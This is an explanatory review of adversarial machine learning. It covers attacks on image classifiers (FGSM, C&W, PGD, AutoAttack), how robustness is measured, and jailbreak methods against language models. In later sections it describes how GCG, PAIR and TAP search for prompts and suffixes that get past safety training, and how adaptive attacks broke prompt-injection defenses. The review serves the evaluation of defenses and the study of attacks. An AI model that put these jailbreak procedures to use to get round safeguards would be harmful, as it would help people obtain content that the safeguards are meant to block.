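# Why a few adversarial attacks become lasting reference standards while most proposed defenses fail

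## Adversarial attacks, defenses and how success is measured

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning models fail, and how to prevent it. Most of the early work concerned image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of labels. In the 2020s much of the field moved on to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and software agents. Researchers publish attacks, which are procedures for finding inputs that a model handles wrongly, and defenses, which are changes to a model or its surroundings meant to stop such inputs from working. A few attacks have remained standard tests for years. When other researchers re-examined defenses using attacks built against them, most lost much or all of the protection their inventors had reported. A figure such as "99% blocked" depends heavily on what the testers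 let the attacker do and how they counted successful attacks.

### The first adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong, usually by a change too small for a person to notice. Two papers from 2013 gave the idea its present form.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files. The detectors scored each file by counting keywords in its internal structure, and a high score meant "malicious". The attacker started from a malicious file and searched for the lowest-scoring version within a set distance of the original. Deleting objects can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. The search used gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Adding five to ten keywords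 was almost always enough to get past a simple linear detector. An attacker who could not see the trained detector but built a copy of it from 100 sample files did only slightly worse.

Neural networks looked much more robust in the same experiment. Biggio and colleagues traced this to the score, which was nearly flat over large regions and so gave the search no slope to follow. The same effect, now called gradient masking, later misled many researchers who designed defenses.

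Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. After such changes, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labeled every photograph in a randomly chosen set "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. About half of the handwritten digits they tested still got the right label under noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, but none did after adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data.

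Later work mostly turns this problem around. It fixes the size of the change in advance and asks how much harm an attacker can do within it. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker's problem is to

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and δ the change to the image. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. A common budget is 8/255, which lets each value move by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The defender then chooses θ to minimize the average of this maximum loss, so the defender's problem contains the attacker's.

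Computing the maximum exactly is usually infeasible for a large network, so attacks approximate it. The best known attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes small steps that increase the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. The main measure of success on images is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a classifier still gets right when each is attacked within the budget. Because attacks are approximate, they can miss adversarial examples that exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it. Robust accuracy also depends on ε. An attack can do well at one budget and badly at another, so *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) recommends looking at the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget.

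### From pictures to text

Developers use safety training to teach language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give the user help that its safeguards (safety training, filters, account monitoring) should block. In a prompt injection, someone attacks the user by planting instructions in a web page or an email. An assistant that reads the text carries them out, for example by sending private files to a stranger.

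*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) defines the jailbreaker's problem as finding any prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where G is the harmful goal and the judge decides whether the model's reply fulfills it. Unlike the image problem, this one has no limit ε on the size of the perturbation, and it uses a judge in place of the loss.

The search is also harder for text than for images. A pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, and the gradient shows which way to change it. Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) with nothing halfway between them, so the gradient gives only a rough hint about which replacement would help. There is also no formula for "harmful" to maximize, so attacks use a stand-in. The best-known example, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), looks for a string of tokens that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. In *Position: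 Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged this kind of optimization to be close to random search in efficiency, and noted that the best attacks often came from human experts.

Jailbreak research has no agreed equivalent of the pixel budget, which limits how much an attacker may change an image. With images, the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, a model that answers "dog" has not been fooled, so the problem only makes sense with some limit on the change. A recipe for a weapon is unwelcome whatever the prompt was, so Rando and colleagues see no natural limit to impose. Pixel budgets are artificial, since real attackers need not respect them, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defended them in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because they make claims exact and because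 a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too.

Anyone can check whether a classifier labeled a panda as a gibbon, but whether a language model's reply is harmful, and useful to someone with harmful aims, is a matter of judgment. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and replies. The simplest judge, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, agreed with the experts 56% of the time. The best agreed 90.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time. Prompt injection is often easier to score, because a tester can check, for example, whether an unauthorized email was sent.

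Attacks on language models are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of attempted goals that an attack achieves as scored by a stated judge. The choice of judge alone can decide how attacks compare. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching, the highest rate of the eight attacks. It succeeded 2.7% of the time, the lowest rate, under a language-model judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. When they read 50 of the final replies from one model, 31 had only translated the request back into English. No judge was stricter on every attack. Another attack had a success rate of zero under a classifier and 37.3% under the language-model judge.

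The number of tries matters as much. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding within 90 attempts, without any improvement to the attack. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without a jailbreak. The language-model judge rated at least one reply harmful for half of the requests.

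In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates support a conclusion only if they estimate the same quantity, with the same kind of goals and the same rule for counting attempts, and if the judge measures that quantity accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a medical example: a new drug isn't shown to be better because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old drug's three-year rate. Published comparisons of attacks often fail to meet at least one of the two conditions.

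### Threat models and Kerckhoffs's principle

A threat model specifies what a defense should withstand. Carlini and colleagues say it should cover the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, a scheme Biggio and colleagues had already used. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model's weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than 0.031 of its range and the attacker has full white-box access.

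White-box access means the attacker can see the model's weights and compute gradients. With black-box access the attacker sees only outputs, either with the probabilities the model assigns to each one or as just the final label or text. In both cases evaluators normally assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883: a system should remain secure when everything about it except the key is public.

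Evaluations should assume that the attacker knows how a defense works, partly because a defender can quickly replace a leaked key but not a leaked design. Carlini and colleagues accept only secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system, such as fresh random numbers drawn for each input. A defense that survives an attacker with full knowledge also survives one with less, but the reverse does not hold. If the attacker in a test doesn't know how the defense works, the defense may pass partly for that reason, and later attackers may find out.

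For similar reasons, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives its attackers a large computing budget. It argues that a defense is not secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours.

Secrecy has some value in practice. Rando and colleagues grant that companies have protected users by layering undisclosed safeguards around their models. But they object that outsiders cannot test these safeguards properly, and so don't know how much protection would remain once the details came out.

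### Averages and worst cases

A static attack is one that the tester fixes before the test and does not change in response to the defense. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular defense, with knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. The two can give very different results for the same defense.

Suppose a tester runs a new filter against 100 known jailbreak templates, each of which can carry any harmful request. The filter blocks 99 of them, so the tester reports an attack success rate of 1%. An adaptive attacker who goes through the same list will find the template that works within 100 tries, and can then use it for every request and succeed 100% of the time. The two rates differ because the tester averages over a chosen list, while the attacker can pick the most effective attack from anything they are able to try. Adding the missed template to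 the filter would lower the tester's figure to 0% but might do little to the attacker's, because the attacker can also write new templates.

Real defenses have shown gaps of this size. Nasr and colleagues tested two that rearrange or mark the text a model reads to keep it on the user's task. Static prompt injections from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that they tuned to each defense succeeded more than 95% of the time.

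Adding more random tests does not close the gap. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly, as the experiments with invisible changes to photographs had shown. Measured robustness also depends on how testers combine attacks. If one attack fools a model on half of the images and a second fools it on the other half, reporting the attacks separately gives 50% robust accuracy for each. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each image, which gives 0%.

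Averages are still useful for some questions, such as how often people who copy old jailbreaks from the internet will succeed. Rando and colleagues thought in 2025 that newer models had probably improved by that standard but had barely improved in the worst case. A defense against a determined attacker has to be judged by its worst case. One working attack proves that a defense can fail, but testing cannot prove that it will hold, because even a hundred failed attacks may mean only that the tester did not look hard enough.

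### Reference attacks and broken defenses

A reference attack is one that later papers routinely run as the common test or baseline. Few attacks reach that position. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on image classifiers and found that a small subset was consistently the most effective. A reference attack can be static or adaptive, depending on how a tester uses it. It is static when run with its default settings against a new defense, and Carlini and colleagues warn that such a test can easily fail for reasons unrelated to real robustness. It becomes adaptive when someone rewrites its objective to suit the defense.

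A defense is broken when its measured protection falls far below its published claim under the threat model its inventors chose. If they promised robustness to changes up to a certain total size, an attacker who succeeds with changes limited by a different measure of size has learned something useful about the defense's limits but has not broken it.

A defense can be broken to different degrees. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and reported circumventing six completely and one partially. One of the six still classified 9% of attacked images correctly, and the partially circumvented defense kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. Nasr and colleagues likewise describe the twelve language-model defenses they attacked as broken "either fully or substantially". The accuracy or success rate that remains after an attack is therefore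 more informative than the word "broken". Carlini and colleagues make this a rule for later papers. If a defense claimed 99% accuracy and a better attack reduced it to 80%, those papers should cite 80%.

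## The image attacks that became reference methods

Four attacks published between 2014 and 2020 shape much of how researchers test image classifiers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image in a single step. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. AutoAttack runs four attacks in a row without requiring the tester to choose settings.

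### FGSM: one step

Szegedy and colleagues found their first adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization routine that was slow because it had to solve a fresh search problem for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with one formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The attack keeps only the sign of each rate, +1 or −1, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This requires one forward and one backward pass through the network.

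The formula comes from a linear model, where it is exact. Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x, the sum of all pixel values multiplied by their weights. Adding a change η to the image adds w·η to the score. If no entry of η may exceed ε, the best choice is η = ε · sign(w), and the score then moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so n = 3,072. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the shift is

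(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

The attack changes each value by about 3% of the brightness range, but this shifts the score by almost a full unit, which reverses any decision with a smaller margin. If every weight has size 0.01, changes of the same size with random signs typically shift the score by only about 0.017, roughly 55 times less, because most of their effects cancel. The gap widens with image size, because the attack's effect grows with n, while the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of n.

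Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At a budget of 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the classifier's error rate rose to 99%. The formula is only an approximation for a neural network, but at the same budget it made one network misread 89.4% of digits.

Researchers now use FGSM mainly for teaching and for fast adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks freshly computed against it. L-BFGS required too much computation for that. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, training on FGSM examples cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that when larger perturbations are allowed, a network can overfit to the narrow set of images FGSM produces and gain no resistance to PGD. In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter made single-step training work much better by starting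 each step from a random point.

### C&W: the smallest change

FGSM fixes the size of the change and makes no attempt to find a smaller one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label t. They wrote attacks for three measures of size. L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any value, as in a pixel budget. The L2 attack, on which the other two build, minimizes

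‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The difference inside f is positive while some other label outscores t and falls to zero when t draws level. Setting κ above zero makes the search continue until t leads by that margin, which gives more confident errors. The attack then proceeds as follows:

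1. Write each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1). This always lies between 0 and 1, so the search can vary w freely without producing an invalid image.
2. Pick a value of c and run gradient descent on w, for up to 10,000 steps in Carlini and Wagner's tests.
3. If the result has label t, lower c so that distance counts for more. If not, raise c. Repeat, closing in on the smallest c that works.
4. Keep the closest successful image and round its pixels to whole brightness levels.

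Carlini and Wagner tried seven formulas for f, and the choice mattered a great deal. Earlier attacks had mostly used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of a label's probability. Its gradient was about half a million times larger at the nearest adversarial example than at the original image. A value of c large enough to move the search away from the original image was therefore far too large later, and the search overshot. Logits change much more evenly between the two images.

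Using logits also let C&W succeed on every image against defensive distillation. This defense made a network's logits about 100 times larger, so the probabilities rounded to exactly 0 or 1 and the cross-entropy gradient rounded to exactly 0, which stalled earlier attacks.

On ordinary networks, the L0 and L2 attacks needed changes two to ten times smaller than the best earlier methods did. The L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than their predecessors, but none of the attacks took more than a few minutes per image.

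### PGD: many steps inside a budget

PGD repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and corrects the result each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)) )

For a pixel budget, the projection Π clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit. Kurakin and colleagues had already used repeated gradient-sign steps in the basic iterative method (BIM). Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget. When training on CIFAR-10, they took seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

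A small example shows why many steps beat one when the loss is curved. Let a and b be the changes to two pixel values, each limited to the range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be

L = 2a + b − 3ab.

At the start a and b are both 0 and both slopes are positive, so FGSM raises both values to 1. The loss there is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, the same as at the start. PGD with steps of 0.25 also raises both at first, but the slope for b is 1 − 3a, which turns negative once a passes one third. After two steps, PGD therefore starts lowering b while still raising a. After four steps a has reached its limit of 1, and the projection holds it there while b keeps falling. After eight steps a is 1 and b is −1, where the loss is 4, the highest value within the budget.

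The same example shows why testers use several random starts. A run that begins close to a = −1 and b = 1 stays in that corner, where the loss is only 2.

How much real networks curve is less clear. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this. In networks whose output consists of many exactly linear pieces, a line in the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. Carlini and Wagner, however, found that the target's logit changed almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because the output may bend only slightly where one piece meets the next.

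The advantage of extra steps depends on how hard the task is. On an undefended network for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs with 1,000 labels, Carlini and Wagner found that one step produced any wrong label as easily as many steps did. But when the attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, one step worked on 2% of images and repeated steps on 99%. Extra steps also matter against networks trained to resist attack. One such network by Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty.

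Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this, the researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy under AutoAttack was later measured at 44.0%. It failed badly for defenses that spoil the gradient or the loss PGD depends on.

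### AutoAttack: four attacks with fixed settings

PGD is still the basic test, but its result depends on the tester's choices. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two common reasons PGD fails. A tester who picks a poor step size will unknowingly overstate a defense's robustness. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that nobody would have to tune it to each new defense.

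The core of AutoAttack is Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its own step size. APGD begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and adds some momentum from the previous step. At fixed checkpoints (after 22, 41, 57 and 70 of its 100 steps, then more often), it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six hand-set versions of PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the networks.

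They also replaced the loss. For an image with correct label y, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 10, 8 and 4, and the first label is correct. The DLR is −2/6, or about −0.33. If a defense multiplies all logits by 100, the classifier makes the same decisions and the DLR stays at −0.33. The cross-entropy gradient, however, rounds to zero. C&W's logit difference grows from 2 to 200, so it still gives a direction but depends on the scale.

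AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order and passes on only the images that the previous attacks failed to change:

1. APGD with cross-entropy tries to cause any error.
2. APGD with a targeted form of DLR tries in turn for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels.
3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that crosses into another label.
4. Square Attack makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that improve its loss. It uses the network's scores but no gradients, and stops after 5,000 queries.

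Croce and Hein (2019) designed FAB, the attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, to work without a step size. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between two labels as flat and estimates the distance to it by dividing the difference between the two logits by the size of the difference between their gradients. It projects both the current image and the original onto this flat boundary, then moves to a point between the two projections, overshooting slightly. Once it has crossed into another label, it steps back toward the original and tries to cross at a closer point. Multiplying all logits by 100 scales the logit difference and the gradient difference equally, so it has no effect on the attack.

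The components fail on different defenses. The table shows the robust accuracy that Croce and Hein measured with each component alone and with all four together, for networks by Mądry and colleagues and defenses by Pang and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, and Xiao and colleagues. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
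|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

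A tester who ran only cross-entropy APGD would have measured 89.5% robust accuracy for Pang and colleagues' defense, when the true figure was zero. FAB had no effect on Xiao and colleagues' defense, while Square Attack, which needs no gradients, cut its accuracy to 20.4%. Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks. Across 49 networks, it never fell more than 12 percentage points short of the best attack, whereas cross-entropy APGD once fell 89 points short.

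AutoAttack needs no tuning because Croce and Hein fixed the number of steps, targets and queries for all datasets, and because its main components adjust to the network or ignore the scale of its logits. This makes it a static attack, and they recommended it as a minimum test for new defenses, not as a final verdict. Defenses that add randomness, for example, require a modified version that averages 20 gradients per step and leaves out FAB.

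AutoAttack has since become the standard attack for reporting robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses, lists robust accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known figure for each of more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). That paper also used AutoAttack's components in a program that assembles attack sequences automatically.

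### AttackBench: comparing attacks on equal terms

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats older ones, but the papers differ in the networks, software and amount of computation they use. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks under the same conditions. The code came from six public libraries and the attacks' inventors. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks.

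Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total through the network per image. A wrapper around the network counted the passes and saved the best adversarial example, since some programs return the last one they find even when an earlier one was better. For attacks that need a fixed perturbation budget, such as PGD, the benchmark doubled or halved the budget until it had a range containing the smallest one that worked, and then narrowed that range.

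The benchmark's score, called optimality, compares each attack with the best result that any of them achieved. For every image, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest successful change found by any attack. From these they drew a curve of robust accuracy against budget for an imaginary best attack. An attack's optimality on one network is

ξ = ( ρ·ε₀ − A ) / ( ρ·ε₀ − A* ),

where ρ is the network's accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the budget at which the imaginary attack fools it on every image, and A and A* are the areas under the curves of the real and the imaginary attack. If ρ and ε₀ are both 1, A* is 0.4 and A is 0.5, the score is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%. The ranking uses the average over all networks. The yardstick is only as good as the attacks in the pool, so a better one could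 lower everyone's score.

| Measure of change | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0, number of changed pixels | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1, sum of all changes | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| L2, straight-line distance | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| L∞, largest change | APGD, targeted, 97.6% | APGD, targeted, 99.2% |

σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD are newer gradient attacks that, like C&W, look for the smallest change. For the usual pixel budget the established methods did very well. On CIFAR-10, BIM scored 94.6% and plain PGD 93.2%, not far behind APGD. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size does not determine the length of the step, and none of the winners used a fixed step size. No attack reached 100%, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several.

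For L∞, FGSM scored 62.9% and C&W 62.5%, both among the five worst results on CIFAR-10. C&W's score reflects the computation it needs as well as its strength, because most versions run 10,000 steps several times by default and the benchmark limited them to 2,000 passes. Its loss function has lasted better than its search procedure. Cinà and colleagues list that loss, the difference of logits, as one of three that most current attacks use, along with cross-entropy and DLR.

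The benchmark also suggests which early attacks have dropped out of routine use. Its list of attacks omits L-BFGS. It includes the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), but JSMA is not among the six L0 implementations with reported results. JSMA repeatedly picks the pair of pixels whose change would most raise the target label's score and lower the others. Carlini and Wagner estimated that on ImageNet each step would take about 2³⁶ operations, or 69 billion, and they could not run it there. On handwritten digits, JSMA changed 56 pixels on average, while their own L0 attack changed 16. One benchmark is limited evidence of what researchers do, but AutoAttack leaves out both attacks too. C&W still uses the idea behind L-BFGS, weighing distance against a loss in the same way and searching for the constant c as Szegedy and colleagues did.

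Some of the largest differences were between versions of the same attack, so a defense can look robust because of the software used to test it. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 measure, APGD scored 90.9% in its inventors' code and about 26% in the library ART. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of five restarts instead of one, which used up the attack's passes before it could try smaller budgets. With more computation the gap might shrink. On ImageNet with a pixel budget, the inventors' version scored 39.1%, against 97% for the library AdvLib, which uses DLR instead of cross-entropy by default. Some versions of FAB and C&W made two backward passes where one would do. Other programs crashed, including a DeepFool attack that failed on certain labels and an L0 attack that failed during projection.

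### Which parts of AutoAttack do the work

AutoAttack takes a lot of compute. In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured how much each of its four attacks contributes by adding them one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Three of the four networks they tested relied on adversarial training, and the fourth used Xiao and colleagues' defense, which masks gradients.

On one of the adversarially trained networks, with a budget of 8/255, cross-entropy APGD succeeded on 28.6% of images, using about 200 passes per image. Adding targeted APGD raised the success rate to 32.2% and the total to 1,440 passes. Adding FAB and Square Attack raised the total to 6,683 passes but did not change the success rate. Results were similar on the other two adversarially trained networks, where FAB and Square Attack changed the outcome for at most one image in a thousand. Random starts and averaged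 gradients also made little difference.

Xiao and colleagues' defense was the exception. Against it, the two APGD attacks succeeded on 76.7% of images, FAB added no further successes, and Square Attack raised the rate to 86.3%. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend the two APGD attacks for ordinary robust models and the full sequence when a tester suspects gradient masking.

That advice saves more than three quarters of the computation, but it assumes that testers can tell which kind of defense they are testing. The shorter sequence would have broken Pang and colleagues' defense but made Xiao and colleagues' look considerably stronger than it was. The two APGD attacks suit repeated checks during development, or new versions of a well-understood method. For a new kind of defense, the extra passes are worth running to find out whether its gradients can be trusted.

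## The jailbreak attacks that became reference methods

Jailbreak researchers keep returning to a handful of methods as baselines, but they have no counterpart to AutoAttack, the fixed sequence of attacks that image researchers treat as a minimum test. The baselines are greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN, all from 2023, and a 2024 attack that combines a handwritten template with random search. Two surveys, by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) and Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), both titled *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), list all five among the typical attacks. GCG and AutoDAN need access to the model's internals. The template attack needs only the probabilities of some output tokens, and PAIR and TAP need only the model's replies.

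### GCG: forcing the first words

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, an automatic search meant to replace handwritten jailbreaks. GCG appends a 20-token suffix to the unchanged harmful request, then changes one token of the suffix per step to make the model more likely to comply.

The search needs a number to improve. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing and restating the request. If t₁, …, t_H are the tokens of that opening and x is the whole input, including the suffix, the loss is

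L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Later papers call this the token-forcing loss. For a ten-token opening, the loss is about 23 if the model gives each token a probability of 10%, and about 1 if it gives each token 90%. The loss doesn't measure the rest of the reply, on the assumption that a model that has started to comply will usually continue.

Zou and colleagues considered forcing the model to give a complete harmful answer, but that would target one specific wording when many others would work, and it would tie the suffix to one request. If the search targets only the first word of agreement, it may find a suffix that makes the model ignore the request and agree to something harmless.

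Each step of the search works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position. This gives a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much swapping it in would lower the loss.
2. Shortlist the 256 most promising tokens at each of the 20 positions, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each to get the exact loss.
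4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss.

With the default 500 steps, the attack evaluates 256,000 suffixes for a single request, or 512 per step. Checking every possible swap would take about 640,000 evaluations per step on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The gradient only has to produce a reasonable shortlist because the third step checks the candidates exactly.

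Most of GCG's parts already existed. An earlier method called AutoPrompt differs mainly in picking one position in advance at each step and testing replacements only there. With the same number of evaluations, this difference raised the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model produced an exact harmful string from 3% with AutoPrompt to 57% with GCG.

Zou and colleagues also searched for universal suffixes by minimizing the total loss over 25 requests. They added each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. One such suffix worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2. To attack commercial models, whose gradients they could not see, they optimized suffixes on the open-weight models Vicuna and Guanaco and reused them. These suffixes worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2, counting a request as a success if any of several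 suffixes worked. Longer optimization eventually made the suffixes transfer less well, apparently because they overfitted to the models used in the search.

### PAIR and TAP: one model rewrites requests to another

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which uses a second language model to search for jailbreaks. PAIR gives this attacker model a harmful goal and asks it for a prompt. The target model answers the prompt, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If the attempt fails, the prompt, answer and verdict go back to the attacker, which assesses its progress and writes a new version. The target receives each prompt without the earlier attempts. By default, PAIR runs 30 conversations with the attacker in parallel for up to three rounds each, so it sends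 the target at most 90 queries.

With Mixtral, an open-weight model, as the attacker, PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 goals against Vicuna and needed ten queries per success on average. It succeeded on 73% of goals against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but on only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. A PAIR attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost about three cents, while GCG took 1.8 hours and 72 GB of memory on a specialized processor. The query counts, 90 for PAIR and 256,000 for GCG, somewhat overstate the difference in computation. Each PAIR query produces a reply of up to 150 tokens and also requires work from the attacker and the judge, while a GCG evaluation only scores a fixed opening of a reply.

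Repeated refinement seems to matter less to PAIR than the name suggests. The method was most likely to succeed in the first or second round, later rounds added less and less, and in conversations longer than 50 rounds the attacker got stuck repeating itself. So much of PAIR's strength probably comes from making many separate attempts. The choice of attacker also matters. With Vicuna as the target, PAIR succeeded on 78% of goals when Vicuna was also the attacker, but on only 69% when the attacker was GPT-3.5, a much larger model. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training got in the way.

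TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, turns these conversations into a tree. In *Tree of Attacks* (2023), the attacker writes b new versions of every prompt it has kept. Before these reach the target, an evaluator model discards any that have drifted from the goal. It then scores the target's replies, and only the w best prompts go on to the next round. With b = 2 and w = 4, four prompts produce eight candidates, of which at most four survive. PAIR is the special case in which b = 1 and nothing is discarded. In tests of the separate parts, branching raised the success rate and pruning reduced the number of queries. Researchers still build on TAP, as *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) does.

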